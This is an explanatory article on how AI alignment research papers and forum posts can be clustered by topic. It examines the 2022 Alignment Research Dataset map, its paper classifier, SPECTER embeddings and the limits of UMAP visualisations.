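# Unsupervised topic clustering of the AI alignment literature

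## What it means to cluster a research literature

Clustering a research literature means using software to group its documents by similarity, without a predefined list of subjects. An analyst first gathers a corpus, the set of documents to analyze. The software then compares the documents by their wording, or by the citations that link them, and puts similar ones in the same cluster. Analysts usually draw the result as a map, with one dot for each document.

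Topic clustering appeals most in fields that have grown faster than attempts to classify them, such as AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems bring about outcomes people want and avoid harmful ones. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) produced the best-known map of this field in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They built a dataset of alignment texts and sorted its forum posts and papers into five clusters. They did this because researchers traded ideas so quickly and through so many channels that newcomers had trouble finding their way, and because existing catalogues left out sources, fell out of date or were hard for programs to read.

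### Fixed categories and groups that an algorithm forms

In supervised sorting, people choose the categories and label some examples by hand. An algorithm called a classifier learns which features go with which label, then labels the remaining documents. Clustering is unsupervised, meaning that nobody supplies labels. The algorithm receives the documents and a way to measure how similar two of them are, and it returns numbered groups.

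Kirchner and colleagues used both classification and clustering. To find alignment papers they had missed, they trained a classifier on papers they already counted as alignment research and on papers outside the field that this research cited. They had no predefined subfields within alignment, so they used clustering to find them. Other researchers use the two methods in sequence. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) first used a trained classifier to pick out sentences about societal matters, based on what people had decided counted as societal. A clustering tool then grouped only those sentences into themes, with at least 300 sentences in each.

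The argument for leaving the categories open is that categories fixed in advance can't reveal groups that their maker didn't anticipate. Kirchner and colleagues called their decomposition "unbiased", which seems too strong because the analyst still chooses the texts, how to compare them and often the number of groups. They acknowledge in the same paper that the number of subfields has "a subjective component".

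One case against this approach comes from outside alignment. *LR-Robot* (2026), which presents a framework for literature reviews with applications in finance, ran BERTopic on 12,666 abstracts. BERTopic, a popular tool that clusters documents and then extracts the words typical of each cluster, formed 54 groups and left 5,298 abstracts, about 42%, outside all of them. The paper attributes this to the literature itself, in which the lines between research areas are "conceptual rather than lexical", and uses categories designed by experts instead. It acknowledges that BERTopic does well on computer science, where computer vision and reinforcement learning (training a program by reward) each have their own terms.

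Alignment research probably contains both clearly separated topics and overlapping ones. A post on decision theory and a paper on training chatbots share few words, but two papers on training models with human feedback may use nearly the same vocabulary even if they belong to rival research programmes. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that semantic similarity between articles in their clusters does not imply a common method or agenda.

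### Clusters and topics

A cluster is a group of whole documents, and each document belongs to at most one cluster. A topic is a theme that recurs across a corpus, described by its characteristic words, and one document can draw on several topics. For example, a topic model (software that infers topics) might give a paper about training a chatbot on its users' ratings a weight of 60% on a topic with words like "feedback" and "preference" and 40% on one with words like "token" and "prompt". A clustering algorithm would assign the same paper to a single cluster or leave it unassigned.

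Analysts often turn topics into clusters by assigning each document to the topic on which it has the largest weight. The survey *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (2024) did this with ten topics from latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model. The researchers then named each cluster by hand after looking at eight of its typical words and at the articles themselves.

Assigning each paper to a single topic loses information, as it did in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of 497 alignment papers. Its annotators could give one paper several labels for what the alignment in it was aimed at, but its automatic method kept only the dominant topic. This treats a paper split 51 to 49 between two topics the same as one split 95 to 5. The name BERTopic is also confusing, because its "topics" start out as clusters of whole documents.

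### Five steps from texts to a named map

Clustering a research literature takes five steps: collecting texts, representing them as numbers, reducing the dimensions of those representations, dividing the documents into groups, and naming the groups. Some methods merge two of these steps or change their order.

Three invented titles illustrate each step. "Would a Perfect Reasoner Cooperate with Its Own Copy?" is a forum post in decision theory, the study of how to choose well. "Recovering a Robot's Reward Function from Human Corrections" is a paper on reward learning, in which a program infers what goals it should pursue from people's behaviour. "Fewer False Answers: Training a Language Model on Human Ratings" is a paper about language models, the programs that run chatbots.

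The analyst first collects the texts, and that choice can already determine which topics the clustering finds. If the analyst collects only papers, the map will leave out the post about the perfect reasoner and may not show decision theory at all. The analyst also needs comparable stretches of text. Both papers have abstracts, but forum posts often have none, so Kirchner and colleagues used the first two to five paragraphs of a post instead.

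Next, each text becomes a list of numbers. The simplest way is to count its words, giving less weight to words that appear in most texts. By this method, the robot paper and the language-model paper share "human", while the forum post shares no distinctive word with either. An embedding instead uses a trained language model to produce the list (768 numbers in the map by Kirchner and colleagues), and texts with similar content get similar lists. "Corrections" and "ratings" can then bring the two papers closer even though the words differ, because both tend to occur where people judge what a machine has done.

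A point with 768 coordinates can't be plotted directly, so a reduction algorithm replaces them with two and is designed to keep near neighbours close together. On the resulting map, the robot paper and the language-model paper would probably be closer to each other than to the post. The size of the gap between these papers and the post means less than a reader might think, because a two-dimensional map cannot in general preserve all the original distances.

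Dimension reduction does not always come before clustering. BERTopic reduces first, as *A Socratic RAG Approach to Connect Natural Language Queries on Research Topics* (2025) describes. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025), a survey of papers on large language models, instead clusters the original embeddings. The colours on a map of the clusters may therefore reflect distances that the map only approximates.

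Then the algorithm divides the documents. If the analyst asks for two groups, the post probably ends up alone, and the two papers go together because both learn from people's judgements. But the post and the robot paper both treat an agent that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, and a representation that gave this more weight would pair them and leave the language-model paper alone. If the analyst asks for three groups, each text gets its own. The texts don't determine which number is right. The survey of 16,193 papers used 50 groups and a method that starts with every paper alone and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the overall spread. Kirchner and colleagues settled on five groups for a much smaller corpus.

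The last step is naming the clusters, which the clustering algorithm does not do. BERTopic lists typical words for each cluster. The survey of 16,193 papers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to label each cluster. The research centre CWTS in Leiden gives a language model the titles of the 250 most cited publications in a cluster and has it write a label and a short summary. Kirchner and colleagues proposed labels based on who had published most in each cluster, then compared the labels with the clusters' most common words.

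A cluster's name affects how readers see the papers. A cluster containing the robot paper and the language-model paper could be called "learning from human feedback" or "applied machine learning", but only the second name suggests that the forum post is not applied work. *A Socratic RAG Approach* also warns that clusters often fail to match established subject schemes, so a cluster with a familiar name may not contain the subject that name usually refers to.

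### Where alignment research appears

Much of the literature is never published in a journal. *Welcome to LessWrong!* describes LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, as "dedicated to improving human reasoning and decision-making". Artificial intelligence is among the most prominent of the forum's many subjects.

The Alignment Forum is a narrower site by the same team. Habryka (2018) presented it in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* on 29 October 2018 as a hub for technical alignment research. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015 according to *AI Alignment Forum*, so one branch of theory had its own website before the wider field did.

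The Alignment Forum's rules affect any corpus that includes it. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, only some 50 to 100 members can post without review. Each new post also appears automatically on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. An analyst who collects both sites therefore has to remove duplicates and recognize that a fairly small group of people partly determines which posts appear on the forum. The forum's team preferred this arrangement to a journal because it allows immediate publication and suits a "pre-paradigmatic" field, one whose researchers do not yet share a basic framework.

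arXiv, which dates from 1991, is a server where researchers post papers, usually before or without peer review. Moderators check that a submission fits the subject and has scholarly value. Their rules change too. Since October 2025, under the policy in *Attention Authors* (2025), the computer-science section takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Position papers argue for a view, as a good deal of alignment writing does. A corpus from arXiv after that date will probably hold fewer of them, or hold them later, whatever researchers are actually writing.

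Posts and papers also differ in style, so software that groups texts by wording may partly separate them even when they cover the same subject. Kirchner and colleagues' dataset had about three times as many Alignment Forum posts as arXiv alignment papers.

### Theory, applied work and a changing vocabulary

Agent foundations is theoretical work on what rational agency and goals are, and it draws on decision theory, logic and probability. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out an agenda for it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of the problems they included was how an agent should learn about a world that it is part of. They argued that testing would not be enough for systems smarter than people, and that researchers also need a formal account of why a system should behave well. As *Some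 summaries of agent foundations work 1* points out, some of this work studies how an ideal agent ought to reason, and some studies how real agents behave. At least some researchers in the field make little use of experiments. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, found it hard even to think how they would be relevant to his research.

Applied machine-learning work trains, tests or modifies actual models. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI as examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces some of that human judgement with a written list of principles.

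Not everyone divides the field into theoretical and empirical research. Kirchner and colleagues found "no universally-accepted decomposition" of it. The Alignment Forum's team did make a similar division when it polled 34 early users on what they wanted to read. "Theory-oriented" research, typical of MIRI or CHAI, scored 4.4 out of 5, and "ML-oriented" research, typical of OpenAI or DeepMind, scored 4.2. Yet Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI, is among the most frequent names in a cluster that Kirchner and colleagues class as applied. The 2025 taxonomy does not separate theoretical from empirical work because many topics contain both, and according to its notes, some of its categories overlap.

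The field's vocabulary has also changed. Soares and Fallenstein wrote about utility functions and Turing machines, while the 2025 taxonomy has entries such as weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The Alignment Forum's FAQ page recommends four introductory series of posts, and a reader commented that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. On the map made by Kirchner and colleagues, publication dates shifted from one region to another, so a cluster there may reflect when its papers were written as much as what they are about.

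Anyone using a cluster map of the literature needs to know which kinds of research lie close together, and whether a gap on the map corresponds to a gap between the people and problems on either side. They also need to know whether the same groups appear when someone changes the method or collects the texts in a different year.

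## Collecting the texts: the Alignment Research Dataset

The Alignment Research Dataset came out of the sixth AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on AI safety projects. Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau, McDonell and Reynolds gathered the texts and released them in June 2022 for other people to search and analyse. Their cluster map covers less than a tenth of the documents they collected.

### What the team gathered

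LessWrong supplied the most documents, about 28,000 posts. The Alignment Forum supplied 2,138, and the team picked 707 arXiv papers by hand. They also gathered blogs, wikis, reports, newsletters and transcripts of audio recordings.

*AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), the guide to version 1.0, describes each document as a machine-readable record. For an arXiv paper, the record holds the title, authors, date, abstract, subject categories, full text and bibliography. The map uses only titles and abstracts, but anyone with the same data could compare full texts or reference lists instead.

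Kirchner and colleagues clustered only the Alignment Forum posts and the 707 papers, which they described as the two largest non-redundant sources. LessWrong is much larger, but it duplicates the forum's posts and covers many topics besides AI.

The forum's members and moderators had already decided which posts belonged there, so the team didn't need to judge them individually. arXiv covers many sciences, so the team had to select papers from it. They started with the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, a list from early 2020 of work on the safety of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale). They then added papers from other bibliographies and some on their own judgement. They selected strictly to minimize the number of papers that weren't really about alignment, but this leaves out borderline papers. The starting list also contains nothing newer than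 early 2020.

### How the classifier found more papers

The number of arXiv papers per year in the collection fell after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept growing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the drop occurred because their search had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to look for them.

The team used their hand-picked papers, called level-0, as examples of alignment research. They used the papers that level-0 papers cite, called level-1, as examples of other research. For instance, a level-0 paper on reward learning might cite a general paper on reinforcement learning, which would count as level-1.

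SPECTER, a language model made for scientific papers, produced an embedding of each paper. The team fitted a logistic regression classifier to 80% of the papers. It learns a weight for each number in the embedding and converts the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that a paper resembles the level-0 papers. The team used the other 20% to check how well the scores separated papers the classifier had not seen. They also scored arXiv papers on quantum physics to see how the classifier handled papers far from the field.

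The classifier reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.75, which means that a randomly chosen alignment paper has a 75% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-alignment paper. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would reach 1.

Next, the team downloaded all the papers in cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, scored each one, and kept those that scored above 75%. They chose this cutoff after looking at how Alignment Forum posts scored and skimming some of the papers. (The AUC, which describes how well the scores rank papers overall, is the same number by coincidence.) The filter added 4,621 papers, about six and a half times as many as the team had picked by hand. With these included, the yearly count of arXiv papers rose steeply.

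### How many of the added papers are about alignment?

An AUC of 0.75 can go with a lot of false inclusions when the papers of interest are rare. Let *p* be the share of alignment papers in cs.AI, *t* the share of those that pass the cutoff, and *f* the share of other papers that pass it. The fraction of accepted papers that are really about alignment is then

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a category holds 10,000 papers, 500 of them about alignment, and the scores of the alignment papers and the others follow bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.75. A cutoff that accepts half of the alignment papers also accepts about 17% of the others. That gives 250 alignment papers and about 1,600 others, so only about 13% of the accepted papers are about alignment. A stricter cutoff that accepts a fifth of the alignment papers also accepts about 3.6% of the others. That gives 100 alignment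 papers and roughly 345 others, which raises the share to 22%, but it misses the other 400 alignment papers.

These figures depend on the assumed bell curves, and the AUC alone doesn't determine the error rate at a given cutoff. If half of the alignment papers scored above every non-alignment paper, and the other half were mixed randomly among the non-alignment papers, the AUC would also be 0.75, but a high enough cutoff would admit only alignment papers. To find the real rate, someone would have to read a random sample of the 4,621 papers and count those that aren't about alignment.

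The AUC may understate how well the classifier did on cs.AI. Level-1 papers are a hard comparison group because alignment researchers cite work close to their own, and an ordinary cs.AI paper on scheduling or logic programming is probably easier to reject. Some level-1 papers may also be alignment papers that the strict hand search left out. Scoring those papers highly would lower the AUC even though the classifier was right.

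The 75% cutoff is less strict than it sounds. A logistic regression score can be read as a probability only for papers drawn from a mixture like the one in the training data. Alignment papers are probably much rarer in cs.AI than in that data, so a cs.AI paper that scores 75% would have a less than 75% chance of being about alignment.

The dataset's later maintainers were cautious about these papers. O'Connell's *add loader script* provides code for loading the dataset, with documentation stating that nobody could verify with certainty that the papers above the cutoff were about alignment. The documentation therefore distinguishes papers that a person had labelled as alignment texts from "unlabeled" ones, and full text is included only for the labelled papers. The code also skips any record with an empty text field, so someone who loaded the data this way would probably never have seen the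 unlabelled papers.

I think the classifier is good evidence that the drop after 2019 came from the search, since the starting list predates most of the missing years. It is much weaker evidence of how many alignment papers there were.

The steep rise in the yearly count could also mislead, because cs.AI as a whole was growing quickly. If a constant share of unrelated papers had been wrongly included, the count would have risen even if alignment research had not grown.

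### Totals that do not match

The five clusters contain 3,201 documents, but the two sources that Kirchner and colleagues clustered hold only 2,845 (2,138 posts and 707 papers), a difference of 356. Neither total includes the 4,621 extra papers, because the team searched for them only after forming the clusters.

The clustering used texts that the team scraped in March 2022, but the published counts describe the June 2022 version. The June version is smaller, although a later scrape of growing sources would normally be larger, and the difference remains unexplained. Someone who downloads version 1.0 can't assume that it contains exactly the documents used for the map, and might get somewhat different clusters even with the same code.

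### What happened to the dataset after 2022

Kirchner and colleagues hoped the dataset would support semantic search, which finds texts by meaning instead of exact words, and had already built a prototype. *AI Alignment Literature* (2022), a blog post from that September, describes how volunteer software engineers formed Alignment Ecosystem Development and set out to make the dataset searchable for alignment researchers. The post's author had built several prototypes by then.

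Volunteers at StampyAI, a project that teaches the public about the safety of artificial general intelligence, took over maintaining the dataset. The project keeps its own copy of the program that collects the texts. It also runs a chatbot that answers questions about AI safety using passages it looks up in the dataset.

The volunteers changed what the dataset contains. *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, their description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, lists 14,271 documents, about half the number of LessWrong posts alone in the 2022 version. The main reason is probably that the newer version includes only "selected posts" from LessWrong. It also includes only selected posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. The description doesn't explain how the posts were selected. The volunteers also list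 YouTube channels, readings from an introductory course and a collection of individually chosen documents.

Even after the selection, the description includes a warning that LessWrong posts give too much weight to "doom and existential risk". The warning is for people who train language models on the data, but it also matters for clustering, because adding the LessWrong posts could produce a large cluster about catastrophe that reflects one website's interests more than the research field's.

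Some documents in the dataset have nothing to do with alignment, because the volunteers scraped several blogs in full and included Arbital, a wiki that covers mathematics as well as AI alignment. *Self-Fulfilling Model Organisms*, a later dataset that reuses some of these texts, includes an Arbital page on what an operation on a set is, with the label "Unrelated". Clustering the whole dataset without filtering it first will therefore produce some groups about other subjects.

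The published data also seems to have stopped growing. In August 2024, the most recent upload listed in StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* was nine months old, from about November 2023, and the files for blogs and YouTube were older still. In 2026, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* described a new database of close to 4,000 papers, built with Anthropic's language model Claude. In the comments, a person working on StampyAI's code called the Hugging Face copy "out of date" and said the code needed work, but recommended reusing it. The code then became the starting point for adding forum posts and blogs to the new database. A map made from the published data, however, would miss nearly three years of research.

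### Does leaving out blogs and reports matter?

Kirchner and colleagues argued that leaving blogs and reports out of the clustering caused little bias. That would be true if few documents were omitted, if most of them also appeared on the Alignment Forum or arXiv, or if they covered the same subjects as the included ones in roughly the same proportions.

Some sources do overlap with the Alignment Forum. One of the dataset's builders commented on the team's forum announcement that they had begun to scrape several other sites and realized halfway through that the posts were already on the Alignment Forum. They based this on a check of "a handful" of posts. Such overlap is plausible for researchers who also post their blog entries to the forum, but the check is weak evidence about organizations that publish reports on their own websites.

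The 2026 database offers a rough check of how well arXiv covers the literature. Its author started from about 350 papers and collected papers that cited at least three of them, a method that tended to miss work without an arXiv version. A commenter asked about Transformer Circuits and Distill, two websites that publish interpretability research. The author found that most of the Transformer Circuits papers were on arXiv and already in the database, with two missing, but that nothing from Distill was there. The commenter, who used to work with the Transformer Circuits team, added that its web pages contain many extra results and that its monthly updates are also valuable.

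The omitted material is also sizable when measured by length. In StampyAI's file list, the blogs and individually chosen documents take up about 126 megabytes, against 197 for the Alignment Forum and arXiv together. The comparison is rough because the files come from a later version of the dataset, and a few long books or reports can take up as much space as hundreds of posts. The map counts each document once, whatever its length, so the omitted sources would influence it much less than their size suggests.

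How the omissions are spread across subjects matters more than how many there are. Researchers in AI governance, who study how institutions should handle advanced AI, often publish reports instead of arXiv papers or forum posts. Leaving out reports could make governance look smaller than it is, and leaving out Distill could do the same to interpretability. Losing 100 documents from across all the subjects would barely change a map of about 3,000, but losing 100 from one small subject could keep it from getting its own cluster.

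The argument therefore seems sound for forum members' blogs but doubtful for reports and for interpretability research published on the web. The dataset already contains many of the texts needed to settle the question. An analyst could run the omitted blogs and reports through the same embedding model and see whether they spread across the existing clusters in similar proportions or concentrate in a few places.

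Some research would be missing even then. Kirchner and colleagues noted that some important topics may have no public documents at all, because researchers think the information would be dangerous to spread. They also acknowledged that counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about. Over two years, a researcher who posts every week adds about a hundred dots to the map, while one who works on a single hard proof adds one.

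## Turning papers and posts into vectors and a two-dimensional map

The embedding determines which texts count as similar on the map by Kirchner and colleagues, and readers can see only as much of that similarity as the reduction to two dimensions preserves.

### How a text becomes 768 numbers

SPECTER, the model that produced the 768 numbers, takes a paper's title and abstract as a single string of text, with a separator between them. The software cuts this string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker in front of them. Each token, including the marker, starts as its own list of numbers. In each of a series of layers, the model updates every list using information from the others, so "reward" ends up with different numbers in a paper about robots than in a paper about dopamine. After the last layer, SPECTER keeps only the marker's list, which by then draws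 on the whole text, as the paper's embedding.

None of the 768 numbers stands for a subject such as decision theory. They are useful only for comparing texts, and one common way to compare two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

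For *a* = (1, 2, 2) and *b* = (2, 1, 2), the products of matching entries add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Both vectors have length 3, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. The vector *c* = (2, 4, 4) is *a* doubled, so its cosine similarity to *a* is exactly 1, which makes it closer to *a* than *b* is. By straight-line distance, *b* is closer, at about 1.41 from *a* compared with 3 for *c*. The two measures agree on the order once every vector is rescaled to length 1, because the squared distance then equals 2 − 2cos(*a*, *b*).

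### What SPECTER learned from citations

An ordinary language model learns by predicting words from the words around them, which gives it little reason to put two papers on the same problem close together. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, therefore took SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, and trained it further on citations. Each training example was a triple: a query paper *Q*, a paper *P* that it cites, and a paper *N* that it does not cite. With *d* as the straight-line distance between two embeddings, the loss (the number that training pushes down) is

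*L* = max(*d*(*Q*, *P*) − *d*(*Q*, *N*) + *m*, 0).

The margin *m* was 1, so the loss reaches zero only when the uncited paper is at least one unit further from the query than the cited paper. If the cited paper is at distance 2 and the uncited one at 2.5, the loss is 0.5, and training moves the cited paper closer and the uncited one away. If the uncited paper is at distance 3 or more, the triple has no further effect. Cohan and colleagues also tried cosine distance, but it worked less well.

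A random uncited paper is often too easy to tell apart from a cited one. If the query paper is about learning a robot's goals, a random paper might be about liver disease. So for each query, the team used three random papers and two harder ones, which the query didn't cite but one of its references did. About 146,000 query papers gave roughly 684,000 triples.

The team then tested the embeddings on seven tasks, such as sorting papers by topic and predicting which papers people view together. SPECTER averaged 80.0 across the scores, compared with 59.6 for SciBERT, which lacked the citation training. Training without the harder examples lowered SPECTER's average to 78.4.

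SPECTER learned from citations but doesn't need them to embed a new text, so it could be used on forum posts, which often have no formal reference list. It gives two texts similar vectors if papers worded like the first tend to cite papers worded like the second. Because it learned these citation patterns from scientific papers in general, it may miss connections that alignment researchers find obvious.

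### Opening paragraphs instead of abstracts

Cohan and colleagues chose titles and abstracts because authors write them as short, complete summaries. The opening paragraphs of a forum post, which stood in for its abstract, may summarize the post, but they may also contain thanks for comments, links to earlier posts in a series or a story. This could make two posts on unrelated questions look alike because both open with "this is the third post in a sequence", or make two posts on the same question look different because only one states the question early.

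When Cohan and colleagues gave SPECTER only a paper's title, without the abstract, its average score fell from 80.0 to 68.1. Its score for sorting papers into broad subjects dropped only from 84.2 to 82.2, but its score for predicting citations dropped from 91.5 to 73.6. If forum posts behave similarly, a poor substitute for an abstract would probably leave a post in roughly the right area but with the wrong close neighbours. The comparison isn't exact, because a misleading opening to a post could do more harm than a missing abstract.

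SPECTER was trained on scientific papers, so the difference in style between papers and posts affects all the posts. The team that made the map listed formatting differences between arXiv articles and forum posts among the biases that remained in the embedding.

Some researchers publish a paper on arXiv and also describe it in a forum post. An analyst could use these pairs to measure how much a text's format affects its position, by embedding both versions and comparing the distance between them with the distance between papers on different subjects. If the two versions are as far apart as a paper on robots and a paper on chatbots, format is distorting the map badly. I expect the effect to be smaller than that, but large enough to matter for texts near the border between two groups.

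### How UMAP draws the map

UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) first builds a network that links each document to its nearest neighbours in the full 768 dimensions. It then searches for a two-dimensional layout that keeps linked documents together.

To build the network, the algorithm finds the *k* nearest neighbours of each document, where the analyst chooses *k*. It gives each link a weight between 0 and 1:

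*w* = exp(−(*d* − *ρ*) / *σ*).

Here *d* is the distance to the neighbour and *ρ* is the distance to the closest neighbour, so the closest one always gets a weight of 1. The algorithm sets *σ* separately for each document so that the document's weights add up to log₂ *k*.

Suppose *k* is 4 and a document's neighbours are at distances 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The weights must add up to log₂ 4 = 2, which requires a *σ* of about 0.89 and gives weights of 1, 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11. If the distances were ten times larger, *σ* would be too, and the weights would be the same. Documents in crowded and sparse parts of the literature therefore get equally strong links, and the network loses most of the information about how crowded each part was.

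A link can differ by direction, because the robot paper may be among the chatbot paper's nearest neighbours but not vice versa. UMAP combines the two weights, *u* and *v*, into one, *u* + *v* − *uv*. For example, weights of 0.57 and 0.32 give about 0.71. A link in only one direction keeps its weight.

To lay out the map, the algorithm gives each document a starting position in the plane and then moves the points in small steps. Linked points attract each other, more strongly if the link has a higher weight, and each point repels a random sample of the others. The steps shrink until the layout settles. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same data give somewhat different maps.

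These forces come from a loss that UMAP reduces, and the shape of that loss makes large gaps on a map hard to interpret. In a simplified version, two unlinked points at distance *r* on the map add −ln(1 − 1/(1 + *r*²)) to the loss. This is about 1.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.11 at 3, and 0.01 at 10, so moving the points from 0.5 to 3 apart lowers the loss far more than moving them from 3 to 10 apart. Once two groups are clearly separate, changing the gap between them barely affects the loss, so the size of the gap need not reflect how different the groups are.

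### The choice of 250 neighbours

Kirchner and colleagues set *k* to 250, so each document was linked to about 8% of the 3,201 documents in the clusters. According to McInnes and colleagues, a larger *k* keeps more of the broad shape of the data but averages away fine detail. A value of 250 suits a map of a few large subfields, though most of the links are weak. Each document's link weights must add up to log₂ 250, or about 8, so at most 14 of its 250 links can have a weight above one half.

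The team reported that smaller and larger values of *k* did not affect the results, but that the map became unstable below 40. It gave no measure of the instability. The result fits McInnes and colleagues' finding that a small *k* tends to break the network into many disconnected pieces. They also showed that with a small *k*, UMAP produces apparent structure from random data. This risk is greater with few documents and noisy data, and about 3,200 texts is not many.

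The map is probably a poor guide to small topics. A distinct group of 30 alignment papers would be smaller than the neighbourhoods at which the map stopped being reliable. Readers who see a small, isolated cluster of dots at the edge of the map should check the titles before concluding that it is a subfield.

### What a reader can and cannot see on the map

Most of the debate about UMAP comes from biology, where researchers use it to plot cells by the activity of their genes. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that such plots do more harm than good. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest in the plot. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no overlap, was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to sharing fewer than about 14 of the 30 neighbours.

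The plot did not preserve distances well either. Chari and Pachter picked out groups in which all the cells were equally far from one another in the original data. Some groups were tightly packed and others widely spread, but both kinds looked the same in the plot. Part of the problem is geometric and no algorithm can solve it, because at most three points on a plane can be equally far from one another.

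Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, accept that the plots distort distances but argue that they are still useful. In plots made with UMAP and t-SNE, an older method of the same kind, between 15% and 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours were also among its ten nearest in the original data. But the neighbours in the plot were of the same cell type more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% in a flat plot that preserves as much of the overall variation as possible. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which might favour methods that show clusters, so the team repeated the test on simulated cells whose true types it knew, and reached the same conclusion.

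I think the defenders are right about the most important use here, which is seeing what kind of research a dot represents. A reader can probably get a fair idea from the dots around it. But readers should use the 768 numbers directly to find the five papers most similar to a given one, because most of its true nearest neighbours may be elsewhere on the map.

The evidence from cells may not carry over fully to texts, but there is some evidence from texts too. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review whose many co-authors include McInnes and Kobak, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into 768 numbers. UMAP and t-SNE both produced groups that matched recognizable topics, such as video games and mathematics. A method that tries to preserve all the distances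 produced a blur, because the distances in 768 dimensions were nearly all alike. UMAP showed larger and more clearly separated groups than t-SNE, which split the topic of countries into individual countries. The number of groups visible on a map therefore depends partly on the program used to make it.

The gaps between islands are the least reliable part of the map. De Bodt and colleagues point out that when genetic data from people around the world are mapped, someone with ancestry from two continents may appear inside one group instead of between the two. Similarly, a paper that applies decision theory to reinforcement learning may end up among the theory posts or among the applied papers, making the space between them look emptier than it is. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* cites several earlier warnings against using such plots to infer how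 far apart clusters are.

A subfield that covers a large area of the map is not necessarily more varied than one that covers a small area. UMAP evens out crowded and sparse regions when it builds the network, and a separate setting, which McInnes and colleagues call "essentially aesthetic", controls how tightly it packs points in the plot. The axes have no meaning either, so it makes no difference whether a group is at the top or on the left.

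Newer tools can show readers some of this distortion. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software that estimates how much a plot stretches or squeezes the data around each point. Without such software, an analyst can still check whether a pattern in the plot also appears in the original data. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), which analyzes what the algorithm optimizes, similarly advises against ever taking an insight from a UMAP plot at face value.

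### Source and date on the 2022 map

Kirchner and colleagues coloured the dots by source, date and cluster. They found the clusters by running k-means on the 768 numbers, so the map's distortions did not affect the clustering. Forum posts and arXiv papers tended to occupy different regions, but the team described the transition between them as "fluent", with no sharp border.

UMAP can create or hide that kind of smooth transition. Chari and Pachter studied embryo cells grown under two conditions and measured how often a cell's neighbours came from the same condition. When they prepared the data one way, the two groups were well mixed in the original numbers but looked more separate in the plot. When they prepared it another way, the groups were completely separate in the original numbers but looked well mixed in the plot.

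The alignment map needs the same check. For each document, an analyst could count how many of its 250 nearest neighbours in the 768 dimensions come from the same source. If source made no difference, about three quarters of any document's neighbours would be forum posts, matching their share of all documents. If arXiv papers had mostly arXiv neighbours, the two sources would be well separated, even if the border between them looks smooth on the map.

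The map shows a gradient from older to newer texts even though SPECTER received no dates, so the gradient must come from the wording. The obvious explanation is a change in subject, for instance as language models became more prominent. The mix of sources probably contributed too, because the Alignment Forum opened only in 2018 and the yearly proportions of posts and papers changed after that.

SPECTER's training could also have strengthened the gradient. Researchers often cite fairly recent work, while the random uncited papers used in training came from the whole collection. A model can therefore reduce its loss a little by learning which words belong to which period. I don't know how large this effect is, but it makes a gradient by date weaker evidence of changing research interests. Plotting posts and papers separately would at least remove the effect of their changing mix.

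### Redrawing the map with a newer embedding model

SPECTER dates from April 2020, so its training papers include nothing on constitutional AI or weak-to-strong generalization. It can still embed a text that uses these terms, because it breaks unfamiliar words into pieces and uses the words around them. But it was not trained on the citations in such work, so a model with more recent training papers would probably separate the newer topics better. This matters more for a map of the literature in 2026 than it did in 2022.

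A model that accepts longer texts would change the treatment of forum posts most, because analysts could embed whole posts instead of relying on the first few paragraphs. Cohan and colleagues expected that full text could improve accuracy, but many papers were not freely available and language models of the time could take only short inputs. Even with full text, the formatting bias could remain or even grow, because whole posts and whole papers differ in length and layout.

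Training on a wider range of writing might reduce that bias, and the Wikipedia plot shows that language-model embeddings can group ordinary prose by topic. But Sentence-BERT, a general model for comparing sentences that some later studies of alignment research use, averaged 67.5 on Cohan and colleagues' tests, well below SPECTER. Those tests covered only scientific papers, so the ranking might differ for forum posts.

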